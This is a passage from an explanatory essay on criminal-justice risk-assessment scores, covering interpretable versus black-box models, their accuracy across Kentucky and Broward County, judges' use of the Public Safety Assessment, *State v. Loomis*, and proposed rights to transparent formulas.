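Suppose 200 defendants each have one prior conviction, 100 in group A and 100 in group B. The true risk is 20% for those with steady work and 60% for those without. Half of group A and a quarter of group B have steady work. A score based only on convictions would be the same for all 200. Adding group membership would improve the score, giving everyone in A a risk of 40% and everyone in B a risk of 50%. That would be unfair to the 25 members of B with steady work, whose true risk is 20%. If the score had included work, adding group membership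 would not have improved it.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan also prove that, in their framework, for every simple rule there is a more complicated one that is both more accurate and more equitable. Suppose the court can release 80 of the 200. If it picks them at random, it will release about 40 from each group, with an average risk of 45%. If it first releases the 25 members of B with steady work and picks the rest at random, about 49 will come from B and the average risk will be about 40%.

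However, American courts could hardly adopt that rule if the groups were races. The obvious alternative is to count steady work for everyone, which lowers the average risk to 22.5% but leaves only 28 places for group B. The theorem shows that a better rule exists, but it does not guarantee that a black-box model on the market is one.

A comparison by Wang and colleagues counts against making a score as short as possible. They compared an EBM with a RiskSLIM score that has three one-point items for predicting reoffending within two years in Kentucky.

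| Model | AUC, black defendants | AUC, white defendants |
|---|---|---|
| EBM | 0.742 | 0.751 |
| RiskSLIM | 0.705 | 0.708 |
| Public Safety Assessment | 0.692 | 0.713 |

The EBM ranked people in both groups more accurately than either short score did. People can read all three models, though the EBM's many curves take much longer. A court could therefore avoid some of the accuracy loss from simplification without buying a secret model.

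### From Kentucky to Florida

Wang and colleagues also tested whether models trained in one place work in another. They defined reoffending as a new charge that led to a conviction. In predicting reoffending within two years, the standard black-box and statistical models lost 3.5–6.0% in performance when trained in Kentucky and tested in Broward County. When trained in Broward County and tested in Kentucky, those models lost 5.1–8.6% and the interpretable models lost 4.6–12.0%.

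The RiskSLIM scores help explain why. Both assign a risk of 12% to no points, 27% to one, 50% to two and 73% to three. The Broward score gives one point for being 31 or younger, one for four or more earlier misdemeanour charges, and one for any charge in the last three years. The Kentucky score ignores age and gives one point each for reaching two, three and five prior arrests. A 25-year-old man whose only prior arrest led to a charge last year gets two points on the Broward score, a risk of 50%, and none on the Kentucky score, a risk of 12%.

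A readable model lets a Kentucky official see that a score developed elsewhere relies on age and ask whether age matters as much in Kentucky, but readability does not make the model transfer better. Wang and colleagues recommend training a separate model for each place and updating it regularly, which is easier for a large state than for a county with few cases.

### How judges use a public score

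The Public Safety Assessment uses nine facts about a defendant, such as age, past convictions and missed court dates. The foundation behind it, now called Arnold Ventures, publishes the points assigned to each fact. Its developers built it using 1.5 million cases from about 300 American jurisdictions.

Kentucky has required judges to consider a risk score at bail since 2011. It first used its own tool and switched to the Public Safety Assessment in 2013. Megan Stevenson, an economist and legal scholar, found in 2018 that the requirement changed bail practice but increased releases only slightly, and that judges gradually returned to their old habits. Wang and colleagues explain that black and white defendants in the same county saw similar increases in release. The apparent growth in racial disparity across the state came from judges in different counties applying the scores differently.

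A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the effect more directly. Kosuke Imai and others reported in 2023 that giving the judge the Public Safety Assessment had little overall effect on decisions. A later analysis found that the assessment did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. The trial covered only one county, but it shows that publishing a good formula may change very little.

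Judges also need some freedom to depart from a score, since they may know about a drug treatment programme that the database omits. Rudin, Wang and Coker suggest limiting this freedom, for example by letting judges lower an estimated risk but never raise it. This would make decisions more consistent and prevent judges from raising a score out of prejudice, but it would also prevent them from raising one in response to a credible threat that nobody had entered on the form. COMPAS leaves out the current charge, so a judge who could only lower its scores would have to ignore the seriousness of the alleged crime when estimating risk.

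### *Loomis* and the right to a glass box

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that relying on a secret formula violated his right to due process. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him, partly because he could check the questionnaire answers and public records behind the scores.

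However, the court limited how judges may use COMPAS scores. They may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or let the scores determine the outcome. Reports that contain the scores must include a warning to the judge that the formula is secret and that some studies have questioned how COMPAS classifies minority defendants. The United States Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

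The legal scholar Brandon Garrett points out that the ruling relies on the judge's discretion to discount the score, although the judge understands the calculation no better than the defendant. Rodríguez's case shows another weakness, because he could check his answers but doing so helped him little.

Garrett and Rudin propose a stronger protection in *The Right to a Glass Box*, first circulated in 2022. They argue that the government should have to justify any black box it uses in a criminal case, and that it will rarely be able to, because interpretable models predict equally well. This goes further than Rudin's general rule for high-stakes decisions because it rests on defendants' constitutional rights. If a black box were clearly more accurate, a court would have to weigh public safety against the defendant's ability to contest the score.

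A 2019 Idaho statute already grants part of such a right. It opens pretrial risk tools to public inspection, lets defendants see the calculations behind their own scores, and stops developers from using trade secrets to block disclosure in a criminal case. It does not require the model to be simple, so a developer could comply by publishing a formula too complex for people to follow.

Newer rules mostly deal with other problems, and neither of the two laws described here requires a readable formula. A 2025 Virginia statute requires a human to make decisions on release, sentencing and parole even when an AI tool makes a recommendation. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Systems that also use other evidence fall under the Act's postponed rules for high-risk uses.

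In August 2025, a committee of the American federal courts published a draft evidence rule, Rule 707, for public comment. Under the rule, machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness would have to meet the reliability standard for expert testimony. This could affect the use of facial recognition or DNA software at trial, but it would do little for people like Loomis or Rodríguez, because the federal rules of evidence generally do not apply to bail or sentencing and do not govern state parole boards.

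### Whether risk should affect a sentence

Judges who agree on every number in a model can still disagree about a sentence. If two men with no record, aged 19 and 45, commit a burglary together, the CORELS list predicts a future arrest for the younger man but not for the older one. A judge who wants to prevent crime might therefore give the younger man a longer sentence, while one who punishes according to blame might give him a shorter one, because young people are often less mature and easier to lead.

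Jessica Eaglin, a law professor, argues that developers already make such choices when they build a tool, including choices about equality and the purpose of punishment, and that they do so without legal guidance. Someone must decide, for example, whether a 40% chance of arrest counts as high risk, and whether an arrest for shoplifting counts as much as one for assault. A public formula makes those choices easier to find and challenge.

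The case for using risk is stronger at bail and parole than at sentencing, because a judge setting bail has to consider what may happen before trial, and a parole board has to judge whether release is safe. At sentencing, the case depends on whether a state may imprison someone longer for a crime he has not committed. Otherwise, even a perfectly accurate and readable score should not affect the length of a sentence. Even if the state may do this, legislators or judges still have to decide how much extra prison time a given increase in risk can justify.
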